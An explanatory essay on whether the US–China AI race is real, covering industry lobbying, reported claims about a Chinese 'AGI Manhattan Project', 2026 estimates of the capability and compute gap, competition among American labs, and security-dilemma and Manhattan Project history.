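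President Trump's administration used the race to argue for removing rules. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day, and David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the model proved the decision right. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said of military AI that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Companies made similar arguments. In 2024, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047, a California bill to require safety testing of powerful models, would let China take the lead. OpenAI's submission on the White House's AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to justify every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data.

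According to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, companies first used talk of an arms race to resist a federal data protection law and antitrust reform, and more recently to win subsidies and other government support. He and Heeks reviewed academic and policy writing on the "AI cold war" and found critics who said that the story exaggerated China's capabilities and served technology firms and defence contractors.

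This evidence shows that companies promoted the story and often stood to profit from it, but not how much they influenced policy. Officials had their own reasons to worry about China and might have adopted many of the same policies without lobbying. Liu accepts that some who tell the story are sincere.

### One race, opposite policies

People have used the race with China to justify contradictory policies. Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) describes an event where Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that selling advanced chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country". Lisa Su, who runs the chipmaker AMD, agreed that the most advanced chips should stay controlled, but also saw an opportunity to spread American technology abroad. Woodhouse's *The AI Race With China Is a Lie* reports that Sacks warns that losing the race would cost the United States its place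 as the world's leading country, yet wants Nvidia to be free to sell China all but its latest chips.

The race narrative creates a similar conflict over regulation at home. Trump's officials cite the race as a reason to leave developers alone. But the Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) points out that the same narrative ties AI to national security, which encourages the government to review and license American models.

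Disagreement about how to respond to a rival doesn't prove that the race is imaginary, but some of these people disagree about what the race is. Biden's officials feared that China would reach AGI first. Sacks says that winning means having the world run on American technology. That is a contest for customers, which has no finish line and is not a race to AGI. His colleague Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". When both groups say that the United States is in an AI race, they seem to confirm each other's fears, although one group rejects the idea that AGI is imminent, which is what makes the other's fear so urgent.

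### The "AGI Manhattan Project" of 2017

The clearest example of a claimed rival for which officials found no evidence comes from an April 2026 New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. Futurism's summary of their findings, *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched "Insane" Plan*, reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman repeatedly told American intelligence officials, beginning in 2017, that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project". He said OpenAI needed billions of dollars of government money to keep up. When officials asked how he knew, he replied, "I've heard things." An official who investigated the claim concluded that it was "just being used as a sales pitch". *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026) also reports that the intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a programme.

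Altman may have believed what he said. China's published AI plan of 2017 was ambitious, and rumours could easily have exaggerated it. But a speaker's sincerity adds little to a claim's credibility when the source is vague. It is mildly encouraging that the officials asked for a source and somebody checked, as a government should when an interested party gives a warning. This was possible because the claim concerned a foreign programme, about which intelligence agencies knew more than Altman did.

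Altman's choice of rival seems to have varied with his audience. In an interview on WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, Marantz says that Altman had been comparing AI to the Manhattan Project since before OpenAI existed, including in a May 2015 email to Elon Musk. The enemy in the Manhattan Project was the Nazis. Marantz says that in Altman's version it was China when the subject was national security and Google when the subject was business.

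Google was certainly a competitor, but a company in a real commercial race may describe it to officials as a national one. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the view that the race to AGI is, in practice, mostly among American companies. If so, a developer can be truthful about the pressure it feels while misleading the government about where that pressure comes from.

Farrow and Marantz also describe a "countries plan" from 2017, in which OpenAI's Greg Brockman reportedly proposed playing governments off against one another, perhaps through a bidding war. Jack Clark, then the company's policy director, described it as a prisoner's dilemma in which every nation had to fund OpenAI and not doing so became dangerous. OpenAI disputes this. According to PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan to pit world leaders*, the company told reporters that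 the characterization was "ridiculous" and that staff had only discussed ways to encourage cooperation. The New Yorker says that it reviewed documents from the time, and that executives dropped the plan after employees talked of quitting. If its account is right, OpenAI considered starting a race among governments so that it could sell to all of them.

### Six signs that China is catching up

Few claims about China are as easy to check as Altman's. More often, people draw too strong a conclusion from something true about the country. Qian, who found that nobody in Washington could say how large an American lead would be enough, examines six such arguments as the "but China" bundle. Three are about the inputs to AI: talent, electricity and data. The other three are about how AI gets used: commercialization, the adoption of open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) and diffusion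 through the economy.

One argument for China's strength is that it trains huge numbers of engineers and that some prominent researchers have returned from the United States. Qian replies with a study of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 of whom still did in 2025. Chinese-origin researchers also make up 35.7% of the top AI researchers in the United States. DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025, and Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth of what American ones do. These figures refute the idea of a mass return, but they are weaker evidence about researchers who never left China. Qian acknowledges that DeepSeek's success is evidence of talent trained in China.

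The second argument rests on China generating about twice as much electricity as the United States. Qian answers that industry uses almost two-thirds of China's power and that the country has less electricity per person. Those points are fairly weak, because a government can direct power to a data centre however little each household uses. A better answer is that electricity is no use for AI without advanced chips, which China is short of. Cheap power lets Chinese companies run less efficient chips, but it does not replace the chips they cannot get. David Feith, who wants stricter export controls, agrees with Qian about this. He calls computing power China's "principal chokepoint" and cites Chinese executives who complain of shortages.

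China's surveillance system and large online population give it less of an advantage in training data than people often suppose. Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of web content, apps such as WeChat block the programs that collect text for training, and Chinese companies have little incentive to share data with one another. So Chinese and American developers initially train their models on much the same, mostly Western, internet. The later stage, post-training, has become much more important. Qian cites an estimate that it used about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing power in early 2024 and would use 55% by late 2026. Post-training needs specialized material, such as practice tasks with checkable answers. Surveillance footage is hard to turn into such material, and China's industry for producing it is still young.

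In the other three arguments, the United States leads at the frontier, but China is better at selling AI, spreading its open models or putting AI to work. On this reasoning, Americans would give up their only lead if they slowed down. Qian thinks that many of these supposed advantages have little bearing on frontier progress and that claims about them are often misleading. Someone mainly worried about Chinese economic power may still have good reason to care about how widely AI is adopted. But a country can use AI well in its factories without getting any closer to building AGI first, and faster frontier progress in the United States would do little to help American factories use the AI they already have.

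Qian finds three recurring mistakes behind the six arguments: people mistake ambitions for achievements, resources for useful capabilities, and single examples for the whole picture. The first two have a long history. Feigenbaum and McCorduck's readers mistook Japan's ambition for a likely achievement, and analysts in 1958 treated Soviet factories as evidence of missiles.

Secrecy and commercial interest cannot fully explain these mistakes, since much of the evidence that would correct them is public. Qian attributes them to anxiety, arguing that people who already fear losing to China look for facts that confirm the fear and overreact when they find them. This is plausible but hard to test. It also applies in reverse to sceptics about the race, since someone who wants AI development to slow down has a reason to notice China's weaknesses.

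### When the warning is right

People who stand to gain from a warning are sometimes right. A company that sells flood defences may be the first to notice that the river is rising. The company's motive affects how much we learn from its warning, but gives us no reason to think the warning is false.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that officials see a 10% chance that a rival is close to AGI. An expert with nothing to gain would raise the alarm 80% of the time if the rival were close and 10% of the time if it were not, so this expert's warning should raise the officials' estimate to about 47%. A company that wants a government contract would raise the alarm 95% of the time if the rival were close and 90% of the time if it were not, so its warning should raise the estimate only to about 10.5%. The officials would learn no more if ten companies with the same incentive repeated the warning.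 Their estimate should stay near 10%, which may still be worrying.

Interests can also lead people to play down a rival. Nvidia, for example, would like to sell chips to China. Woodhouse reports that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has asked whether it really matters who gets there first.

Honest analysts have also seriously underestimated rivals. In July 1949 the CIA judged that the Soviet Union would most probably have an atomic bomb in mid-1953, and could not have one before mid-1950. The Soviets tested one on 29 August 1949. The agency repeated its forecast on 20 September, three weeks after the test and three days before President Truman announced it. In a 1974 essay, the strategist Albert Wohlstetter compared American forecasts of Soviet ICBM numbers in the 1960s with the numbers the Soviets then deployed, and found that the forecasts were nearly always too low. By about 1970 the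 Soviet Union had more ICBMs than the United States.

Something similar may have happened with AI. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* argues that neither government has much incentive to disclose its progress or difficulties, so the true state of the competition is rarely visible until some event reveals it. DeepSeek's R1 did this when it showed that the gap was much narrower than Americans had assumed. Even *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, which opposes racing, reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months.

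These cases rule out any simple correction, such as halving every estimate of a rival. They also suggest how one error can lead to another. The analysts who expected 500 Soviet missiles had been surprised in 1949 and again by Sputnik, and those who expected too few in the 1960s came after the embarrassment of the missile gap. No one can prove that the earlier mistakes caused the later ones, but an agency that has just been wrong in public has an obvious reason to adjust its estimates in the opposite direction. Qian thinks many Americans are still reacting to the "DeepSeek shock" and suspect a hidden Chinese advantage even when measurements show China behind.

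## How close the competitors are in late 2026

Chinese companies release powerful AI models that anyone can test. Even so, China may not be a real competitor in a race to AGI, either because it is not trying to build AGI first or because it is too far behind to win. Evidence from 2026 has made it harder to say that nobody in China is trying, but also harder to say that China has caught up.

### Measuring the gap

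Evaluators usually measure the gap in months. They test a Chinese model, find the first American model that did as well, and count the months between the two releases. The research group Epoch AI does this with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. For example, Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in November 2025, scored about 145. OpenAI's o3 had passed that score in April, so the Chinese model was almost seven months behind. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Every model at the top of the index in that time has been American.

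The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, is the American government's own AI evaluator. In the spring of 2026, it estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind (CAISI, 2026). CAISI used a method from exam marking that estimates an ability *θ* for each model and a difficulty *δ* for each question. The model's chance of solving the question is 1/(1 + e^(δ − θ)), which is 50% when ability and difficulty are equal.

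On CAISI's ability scale, each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by 10. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times as high. If the Chinese model solves a task half the time, the American one should solve it about 93% of the time.

DeepSeek's own figures imply a gap of only about two months. Much of the disagreement with CAISI's estimate comes from the choice of tests. On one set of competition mathematics problems, DeepSeek V4 Pro got 97% and GPT-5.5 got 100%. On an unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language, they got 44% and 78%. CAISI's estimate deserves more weight because CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results, while DeepSeek chose which tests to report.

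CAISI answers to political appointees. When it tested earlier DeepSeek models in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the announcement by NIST, its parent agency, to declare that "American AI dominates". But evaluators with other interests have found gaps of a similar size. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Britain's AI Security Institute put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, estimated the gap at 4.4 months.

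Later in the year, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used Epoch AI's index of hacking ability to test GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. A second evaluation by CAISI (2026) covered the previous version, GLM-5.2. Together the estimates look like this:

| Source of the estimate | What it covers | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese models since 2023 | 7 months on average |
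| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months overall, 4 on hacking |
| British institute, mid-2026 | Open-weight models | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Open-weight models | 4.4 months |
| Barry, November 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking only | 6 to 7 months |

The best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American, so comparing open models with closed ones measures nearly the same gap as comparing Chinese models with American ones. Both comparisons leave out unreleased models, so the gap between the two countries' best internal systems could be longer or shorter than any of these figures.

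A gap in months can also shrink without the follower getting any closer in ability. In the first months of 2026, Epoch AI found open-weight models an average of four months and 8 index points behind closed ones. By Epoch AI's figures for reasoning models, the leading score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points would take about seven months. If American companies now gain 8 points in four months, the lag is shorter partly because they have sped up. In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz makes the same point about Moonshot's next model. He puts it about six months behind, which is fewer months than before, but says "the months are denser now".

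### The summer when China caught up

Kimi K3 came out in July 2026 and briefly seemed to settle the argument over how close the competitors were. It ranked third in the world on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute published a paper titled "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. David Sacks, by then Trump's former AI adviser, had already changed his estimate. In June, he gave the United States a lead of six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Within weeks, he said GLM-5.2 was as good as the models then available from OpenAI and Anthropic (The Next Web, 2026).

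These claims were soon out of date. By mid-September Kimi K3 had fallen to ninth because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had released newer models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that by late November the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. Artificial Analysis had changed its tests since July, so the scores from the two months can't be compared directly, but an 18-point gap is wide on any version of the index.

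Even in July, Kimi K3 trailed American models at some tasks. The British and American institutes jointly tested whether it could exploit known flaws in the Chrome browser. It gained full control in none of the 41 cases, while the leading American models did so in 20. The Decoder reports that in a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models.

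Percentage gaps are some of the most quoted evidence that China has caught up. Rogelberg (2026) reported in April that Stanford's AI Index found the gap in chatbot performance had nearly closed. CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S* puts it at 2.7% in March 2026, which is larger than the 2% that *Mutually Assured Deregulation* reported in 2025. In October, a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst put the gap at a record low of 3%, based on LiveBench test scores of 81.1 for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and 83.4 for Anthropic's best model. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports that only three of the top 15 models on that test were Chinese.

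A gap of 3% can mean very little if the test is too easy to separate strong models. DeepSeek V4 Pro was 3 points behind GPT-5.5 on the mathematics problems and 34 points behind on rewriting software. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that a fixed set of tests gives a misleading history because every benchmark is a product of its era. As models improve, they bunch together near the top of older tests, even if the leader is still pulling away on harder ones.

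### How much of the progress is borrowed

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of aggressively using distillation to extract capabilities from American models. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress.

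Nobody has cleanly measured how many months distillation takes off the gap between American and Chinese companies. Tom's Hardware suggests that the gap may grow from three to six months to about nine, as American companies make distillation harder and data centres elsewhere in Asia stop renting advanced chips to Chinese customers. If that is right, distillation and rented chips together narrowed the gap by roughly three to six months. But this is a journalist's estimate, and some of the widening would have happened anyway as American companies released better models.

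Mowshowitz thinks distillation from Anthropic's Claude was clearly part of Kimi K3's success, but far from all of it. With 2.8 trillion parameters, Kimi K3 was the largest open model yet, and size alone explains many of its gains. Its preliminary score on the Epoch index was also exactly on the earlier trend for Chinese models, so there was no sudden jump to explain.

### Chips, computing power and money

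The gap in resources is much larger than the gap in test scores. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT chip will perform 2 quadrillion low-precision operations per second, while Nvidia's Rubin R200 can perform 50 quadrillion when running a model. A Chinese company would need 25 of Huawei's chips to match that speed. The Nvidia chip's memory is also twice as large and about five times as fast.

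China could make up for weaker chips by producing many more of them, but it has the most trouble with production. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) translates remarks that several Chinese laboratory leaders made at a summit in Beijing in January 2026. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's principal AI researcher, named production capacity as a main bottleneck, especially the lithography machines that print circuits onto chips. Lin Junyang, who led the technical work on Alibaba's Qwen models, said that the United States might have 10 to 100 times as much computing power overall.

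A more careful count gives a smaller ratio but is out of date. *US vs China*, an anonymous compilation, cites an Epoch AI dataset from March 2025 with the equivalent of 850,000 Nvidia H100 chips in the United States and 110,000 in China. The dataset covered only 10–20% of the world's capacity, and Chinese owners may have been better at keeping their machines out of it. Still, Lin's remark and the dataset both suggest that the United States has at least several times as much computing capacity as China. The shortage has reportedly led Z.ai, which lost access to advanced chips, to postpone releases.

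American private investment in AI reached $285.9 billion in 2025, according to CIW, which is 23 times China's $12.4 billion. The true ratio is lower because the Chinese state invests through its own funds. Even so, Mowshowitz's *AI #192* reports that Anthropic alone arranged $63 billion of debt in October 2026 to pay for chips, about five times China's private AI investment in all of 2025.

Distillation and efficient engineers partly explain how Chinese laboratories stay only about seven months behind with far fewer resources. Another reason, according to Yao, is that Chinese researchers are confident of reproducing an approach within months once someone has proved that it works. He added that too few of them take risks on untried approaches, and he thought that leading a new paradigm might be the core problem China had yet to solve.

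If American companies stopped work, Chinese companies might reach the same point seven months later, but the seven-month gap is little guide to how fast they would go after that. So far they have been following work that others had already done. Beyond the frontier they would have to work out the next steps themselves, with a fraction of the computing power for experiments. They might manage it, since DeepSeek has produced original methods.

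A secret state programme would face the same shortage. If China has perhaps a tenth of America's computing power, and its best-known companies are using much of that, a secret project would have to use part of what remains or take chips from companies that are already complaining about the shortage.

### What the Chinese government says it wants

The State Council, China's cabinet, set out the AI+ Initiative in August 2025 to combine AI with fields such as manufacturing and scientific research. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, describes its goal as integrating AI across 90% of the economy by 2030 and notes that the United States has nothing like it.

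The 15th Five-Year Plan followed in March 2026 and raised AI's importance further. By VandeHei's count, it mentions AI 52 times, about five times as often as the previous plan, and computing power has its own chapter. The plan is more cautious about general AI, with a line about exploring paths to it. An adoption target with a number and a deadline commits officials to far more than an instruction to explore.

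In April 2026 the China researcher Kyle Chan told a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers' goal "is not to achieve AGI" but to use AI as a general-purpose technology across many sectors. He also said that China's military and security agencies had long wanted AI for offensive as well as defensive purposes. A country can be dangerous because it pursues military AI, even if it isn't trying to reach AGI first.

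Chinese academics who write about strategy often endorse the emphasis on use. In *China's AI Strategy*, Di describes the United States as pursuing a moment of technological transcendence while China follows a pragmatic path. Di urges Beijing to compete for customers, using subsidies and diplomatic pressure to get other countries to adopt Chinese AI. In Sinification's *China's AI Path and the Needham Question*, Huang Ping argues that China should aim for approximate parity with the United States and not try to crush it. Both wrote in 2025, and neither speaks for the government.

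In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's leading theoretical journal, published an article on an intelligence explosion. The argument for racing depends on that idea, and the article shows that interest in it extends beyond California. But the article doesn't show that the government has funded or ordered a race, and officials who read it could conclude that they should prevent an intelligence explosion. VandeHei thinks the leadership worries most about AI turning against its rule, which would give it a reason to hesitate before building a machine it might not control.

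### What Chinese laboratories say they want

China's laboratories are more ambitious than its government. For years, many experts said that nobody important in China was "AGI-pilled", meaning convinced that AGI is achievable and worth building above all else. Thompson (2026) reports in *How China Thinks About AI* that experts are becoming less certain of this. A leaked transcript of a closed investor meeting in May 2026 showed that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, is devoted to building AGI. Chinese researchers are also publishing more papers on what they call "L5" AI, which would control its own improvement without human intervention.

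Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson that DeepSeek and Moonshot both give AGI as their goal, and that other laboratories talk on earnings calls about trying to unleash recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Chorzempa described himself as an outlier for thinking that Chinese firms take these goals so seriously. He also said that the firms see themselves as fast followers, expecting American laboratories to solve the hard problems of alignment and security and planning to build on that work.

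Companies have reasons to talk about AGI whether or not they are close to it. Such talk attracts researchers and investors, and Moonshot is preparing to sell shares to the public. Liang's remarks are somewhat more credible than an advertisement because he made them in private, although his listeners were investors.

Chinese scientists may also picture AGI differently. In an essay that Thompson quotes, Qian argues that they tend to expect it to emerge slowly, through robots that learn from the physical world, while Americans expect a sudden explosion driven by software. Qian suggests that people in each country expect the future that suits it, since China has more factories but too few chips, and the United States has the chips. If the Chinese view is right, rivals would probably have plenty of warning before AGI arrives, but if the American view is right, laboratories that were preparing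 for the slow route would be badly placed to win.

A company does not count as racing just because it has a slogan about AGI. If it plans to follow the leader closely and let the leader solve the hardest problems first, it is not mainly trying to reach AGI before everyone else. It could quickly start racing if it saw a chance to win.

### Is China racing?

Matt Sheehan, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks that Americans ask whether every new AI result means AGI is close, while China's leaders look at results without that conclusion in mind. He told Thompson that AI is now by far the technology those leaders care about most, but that they value it for its potential to improve a huge number of industries. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who helped trace the American race narrative to Silicon Valley, similarly thinks the Chinese state is pursuing adoption rather than racing to build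 superintelligence.

By contrast, Amodei, Aschenbrenner and the congressional commission that recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI regard China as a rival that the United States must keep behind it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent holds a version of this view. According to Sheehan, he has said that if America loses AI to China, it is all over.

The two sides disagree less about the facts than one might expect. Aschenbrenner's forecast of a Chinese effort was conditional, so it is compatible with China's leaders not yet having grasped the importance of AGI. In a passage that Qian quotes, Amodei writes that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, projects linked to the Communist Party "will pull ahead". This requires only that Chinese companies keep working while American ones slow down, so his argument does not depend on the Chinese state.

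If the American lead is seven months and American companies pause for ten, Chinese laboratories working at their present speed would end up three months ahead. But if half of that speed depends on having a leader to copy, they would make only five months of progress during the pause and still be two months behind. Amodei's warning therefore holds for a long enough pause, but how long that is depends on how much Chinese progress comes from copying, which nobody knows well.

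The harder disagreement is about what China's leaders would do if they came to see AGI as near and decisive. Sheehan, like Fearon, doubts that AGI would be decisive against a nuclear power, but still thinks the two countries' laboratories face a real prisoner's dilemma. So someone can believe that China's government is not racing and still worry that neither side will slow down alone.

Evidence from 2026 undercuts claims on both sides. China's leading developers are interested in AGI, contrary to what some sceptics said in 2024 and 2025, and the *Qiushi* article suggests that some people in the Party are too. But Chinese models are still behind, their developers are still short of chips, and the gap probably widened during the autumn, nearly two years after DeepSeek's success in January 2025 led many people to conclude that computing power hardly mattered and that parity was close. American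 companies have kept their lead largely with private money, which weakens the case that the commission's 2024 proposal was necessary.

Chinese companies are real competitors and are trying to build AGI, but they are well behind. China's government seems capable of trying to build it first but does not seem to have chosen to, though that could change within a year. If AGI arrives gradually, a follower seven months behind is close enough to share most of the benefits. That gap might be decisive in a sudden intelligence explosion, and the leading country would probably widen it because it has far more computing power.

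### American companies racing one another

An American laboratory's closest competitor is usually another American laboratory. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the Epoch index for about a year after its release in March 2023. No model since then has led for much more than three months, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest lead, which ended when Google released a better model in March 2025. Chinese models, by contrast, have never been less than four months behind.

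The releases of late 2026 came close together. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #190* that Google released Gemini 4 Argon and Meta released Muse Wonder in the same week of October. Two weeks after Argon, Google announced a much stronger model, Gemini 4 Carbon. In November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, and OpenAI soon followed with GPT-6.2 Astra. The two models had the same score on the Epoch index, according to Mowshowitz in *AI #195*. Google also released two more models in November.

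A lot of money depends on how the companies rank. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, and its customers can switch to OpenAI or Google if those companies offer something better. A company that has sold shares on the promise of being the best would also find it hard to accept third place, and the Business Times describes Anthropic and OpenAI as seeking valuations of around a trillion dollars in their stock market debuts while advertising their superior capabilities.

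Anthropic's recent conduct suggests that its American competitors constrain it more than China does, although the companies' public statements, like Amodei's warning, point more often to China. At the end of November, Amodei announced in an essay that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. An American lead of seven months over China could absorb four such delays, but Anthropic had no lead over OpenAI on the Epoch index. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that the same essay set out what AI legislation should include. Unlike a voluntary delay, a law would also bind Anthropic's American competitors.

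The delay is also evidence against the strongest version of the commercial explanation. If competition left companies no choice, Anthropic could not have slowed down. It may have judged that waiting six weeks would barely hurt its business, or that the risks justified the delay even if it did.

### If China disappeared

If every Chinese AI company closed tomorrow, American laboratories would still be within about three months of one another, with the same customers and investors. In the patent-race models, a leader slows down when its nearest competitor gives up, but each of these companies would still have its nearest competitor, so they would probably keep up most of their current pace.

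In July 2026 a Chinese model ranked third in the world, but by late November the best Chinese model was far behind. American companies should have slowed down a little over that period if they were hurrying mainly because of China, yet they put out one major release after another in the autumn. This does not support that explanation, but it is a weak test, because companies plan models many months ahead and could have been worrying about the next Kimi.

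China does put commercial pressure on American AI companies. Its open models are cheap, and Mozilla found that seven of the ten models developers used most in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hundreds of models, were Chinese. Cloutier and colleagues say investors fear that the leading laboratories will lose their profit margins if open models stay good enough at a fraction of the price. The best protection is to stay clearly ahead, so cheap Chinese models give American companies a reason to hurry that has nothing to do with national survival. It is unclear how strong that reason is. Tom's Hardware cites figures showing that closed models took 96% of the revenue from models on OpenRouter between May and September 2025, and American companies are beginning to release good open models too.

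If China weren't in the race, the effect would be greatest in Washington. Thompson often hears people in the industry argue that America must slow down but can't unless China does, and that China won't. Without China, that argument would no longer hold, and neither would the most common objection to regulating American developers.

Competition among American companies explains most of their hurry, but not why their government allows it. Each company would lose its place if it slowed down alone. The government could slow all of them at once, but it refuses, saying that a foreign rival would then win.

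## How a race can outlast an absent rival and create a real one

As happened with the atomic bomb, one state's race can continue after the rival that prompted it has dropped out, and it can give another state a reason to start. Yet American officials who refuse to slow their AI companies say that China would carry on and win, treating China's effort as unaffected by American policy.

### Fear and ambition

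In a security dilemma, states can frighten each other without wanting to. Jervis (1978) argued in *Cooperation under the security dilemma* that the problem is milder when a state that trusts its rival has little to lose if the rival lets it down, and when defence has the advantage over attack. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* explains that Jervis also thought it mattered whether states could tell defensive measures from offensive ones. For example, border forts worry the neighbours less than a tank army does.

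AGI does badly on all of these counts. Advocates of racing think the loser would lose everything and the winner could overwhelm any defence. Outsiders cannot tell what a project is for by looking at its data centres, because a model that repairs software can also find weaknesses in a rival's networks.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* summarizes Jervis's account of two opposite ways a state can misjudge its rival. In the spiral model, a state threatens or punishes a rival, expecting better behaviour, but the rival becomes frightened and more aggressive. The first state decides that it was too lenient and punishes harder, so two countries with only minor differences can end up at war. In the deterrence model, a state makes concessions to an ambitious rival, which sees them as weakness and demands more. When the state finally issues a serious warning, the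 rival ignores it.

The two models imply opposite policies. Export controls and talk of winning a race could spur China on if it is fearful, while an American pause could tempt it to sprint if it is ambitious.

People caught in a spiral often fail to notice it. According to the MIT notes, leaders tend to believe that circumstances forced them to act aggressively and that the other side knows this, so they mistake its reaction for unprovoked malice. Van Evera, in *Three Types of Spirals*, separates this from cases where leaders know they are threatening a rival but see no other way to be safe. His examples of leaders who did not know include the Americans who advanced towards China's border in Korea in 1950 without realizing that China considered it vital to keep them away. A government that thinks it is merely responding to a race is especially likely to make this mistake.

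According to the MIT account, threats work best against a state that is an aggressor and knows it. Concessions are most dangerous when the other state is strong or when they would make it stronger. This last condition counts against restraint in AI, because a rival that catches up during a pause keeps what it has learned.

Researchers offer little guidance on when each model applies, according to the political science site Good Authority, but some evidence can help a state judge whether its rival is fearful or ambitious. Either kind of rival might arm after you do, so it is more useful to check when its programme began to grow. If it was already growing before you did anything threatening, you did not cause it, though you may have sped it up. If you ease off, a fearful rival should slow down, while an ambitious one should carry on or accelerate. Private records are better evidence than public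 statements, since an ambitious government will also say that it is only defending itself.

Even good evidence about a rival can go out of date. Discussing America's dealings with North Korea in *Psychology and Security*, Jervis says that such a relationship can change in nature as attempts at agreement fail. A rival that was afraid at first may therefore stop responding to reassurance.

### The race against a German bomb

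The fear that started the American bomb project was reasonable. In December 1938 chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom. Leo Szilárd, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany in 1933, already had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction and saw that Germany might use one to build a bomb. In August 1939 he helped draft a letter, signed by Albert Einstein, warning President Roosevelt that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs and that Germany had stopped selling ore from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized. Germany had some of the world's best physicists, and its army started a uranium research programme within weeks of the outbreak of war.

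The Americans moved slowly until 1941, when British scientists reported that a bomb was feasible. In the summer of 1942 the US Army set up the Manhattan Project to build one, and General Leslie Groves took charge in September.

By then Germany was dropping out of the race. Early in 1942 German army officials had concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and they handed the research over to civilians. In June the physicist Werner Heisenberg briefed Albert Speer, the armaments minister. Speer wrote in his memoir, *Inside the Third Reich*, that he gave up on a bomb by the autumn because the physicists told him to expect nothing for three or four years. The physicists kept working on a small reactor but never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction, which the Americans did in Chicago in December 1942. By common estimates, Germany spent about a thousandth as much on its project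 as the United States.

The Germans did not know they had a competitor to fear, so this was not a spiral. Many of their physicists assumed nobody could build an atomic bomb during the war. When ten of them, held captive by the British, heard about Hiroshima, some at first refused to believe it.

The Allies did not know that Germany had given up on the bomb, and they attacked its programme several times. The German reactor needed heavy water, which came from a plant in Norway. Saboteurs blew up the equipment in February 1943, and American bombers hit the plant in November. In February 1944, more than a year after Speer had given up on the bomb, saboteurs sank a ferry carrying the remaining heavy water to Germany, killing 14 Norwegian civilians.

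Firm evidence came from the Alsos mission, a team that followed the Allied armies through Europe looking for German nuclear research. In Strasbourg in late 1944, its chief scientist, Samuel Goudsmit, read the papers of a leading German physicist and concluded that Germany had no bomb and was not close to building one. In his book *Alsos* (1947), Goudsmit recalls telling an American officer it was wonderful that the United States would not have to use its own bomb. The officer replied that if the country had such a weapon, it would use it. Groves stayed cautious about Germany until April 1945, when the mission seized more than 1,000 tons of German uranium ore. His caution is understandable, since one set of papers could have been misleading.

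Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, had joined the work on the atomic bomb only because he feared that Germany would build one. In his essay *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), he writes that he asked to leave as soon as he learned, late in 1944, that the Germans had abandoned their bomb project. He left on Christmas Eve, and as far as historians know, no other scientist quit for that reason.

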